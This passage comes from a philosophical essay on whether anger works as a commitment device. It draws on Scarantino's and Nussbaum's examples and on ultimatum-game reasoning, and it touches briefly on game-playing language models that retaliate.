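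Human anger may well have originated as a strategy, but calling it a strategy is misleading about how an angry person decides. For a language model that copied its anger from human writing, even the claim about origins is doubtful. A policy trained in games may retaliate because retaliation worked during training, without anything like a feeling causing it.

### Committed but not angry

An agent can have all four marks of a commitment-like state without being angry. Suppose a program plays the $10 ultimatum game and publishes its code. If a proposer offers it less than $4, it rejects that offer and the proposer's next ten offers, whatever they are. If each of those ten offers is $5, the program gives up $50 to carry out its threat. Another player's conduct triggers the refusals, which go against the program's present interest, last for ten games, and can be predicted by anyone who reads the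 code.

A sensible proposer would therefore offer at least $4. But the program isn't angry on any of the theories above. It feels nothing, has no concept of a wrong, and has no other aims that an urge could interrupt. Nothing about it changes except which offers it refuses.

People can also keep commitments without being emotional at the time. Scarantino describes a man who turns down a chance to cheat on his wife because he expects to feel guilty afterwards. Scarantino doesn't count this as an emotional action, because the man isn't feeling guilty yet. The man is using a prediction about his feelings as he might use a weather forecast. The trustee in the models of guilt described earlier does the same when he compares $14 minus his future guilt with $10. The trustee's promise is credible because he is capable of guilt, even though he never has to feel any.

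A plan can also outlive the anger that produced it. Scarantino allows that a tenant who takes his landlord to court a month after a row may still be acting out of anger if he formed the plan while angry, the plan serves the anger's goal, and some of the urge remains when he acts. If the urge has gone completely, Scarantino leaves open whether the action is still emotional. The tenant might feel nothing at the hearing and attend only because he put it in his diary three months earlier. A language model that writes "never trust Italy again" in its diary and follows the note many turns later could be in a similar position. In both cases, the target has as much to fear as from someone who is still furious.

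### Angry but not committed

Anger gives an agent an urge to retaliate, but other concerns may override it. In another of Scarantino's examples, an employee's boss insults him at a meeting. He feels a strong urge to attack the boss, quickly decides that his career matters more, and the urge dies away. On nearly any theory of emotion, he was angry. But if he always puts his career first and his boss knows it, the boss can insult him without risking retaliation.

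In a separate article, Scarantino rejects the argument that because actions don't always follow emotions, emotions can't cause them. An emotion can make an action more likely without making it certain. Whether it works as a commitment device depends on how much more likely it makes the action. Suppose the boss gains the equivalent of $100 from humiliating the employee and would lose $1,000 if the employee complained. He will hold back only if he thinks the chance of a complaint is above 10%. If anger raises that chance from 1% to 5%, the employee is five times as likely to complain, but the boss still has no reason to hold back.

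Anger may fail to support a threat even when nobody suppresses it, depending on what the angry person wants. Nussbaum argues that anger is reasonable only when it aims to prevent further offences and contains no desire for payback. Suppose Jones feels only this kind of anger and cares only about preventing thefts from himself. Once he has moved to a distant city, Smith can't rob him again, so Jones has nothing left to prevent and no reason to spend a day in court. Smith can work this out before he takes the briefcase, so he isn't deterred, as he would have been if Jones had the desire for payback that Nussbaum criticises.
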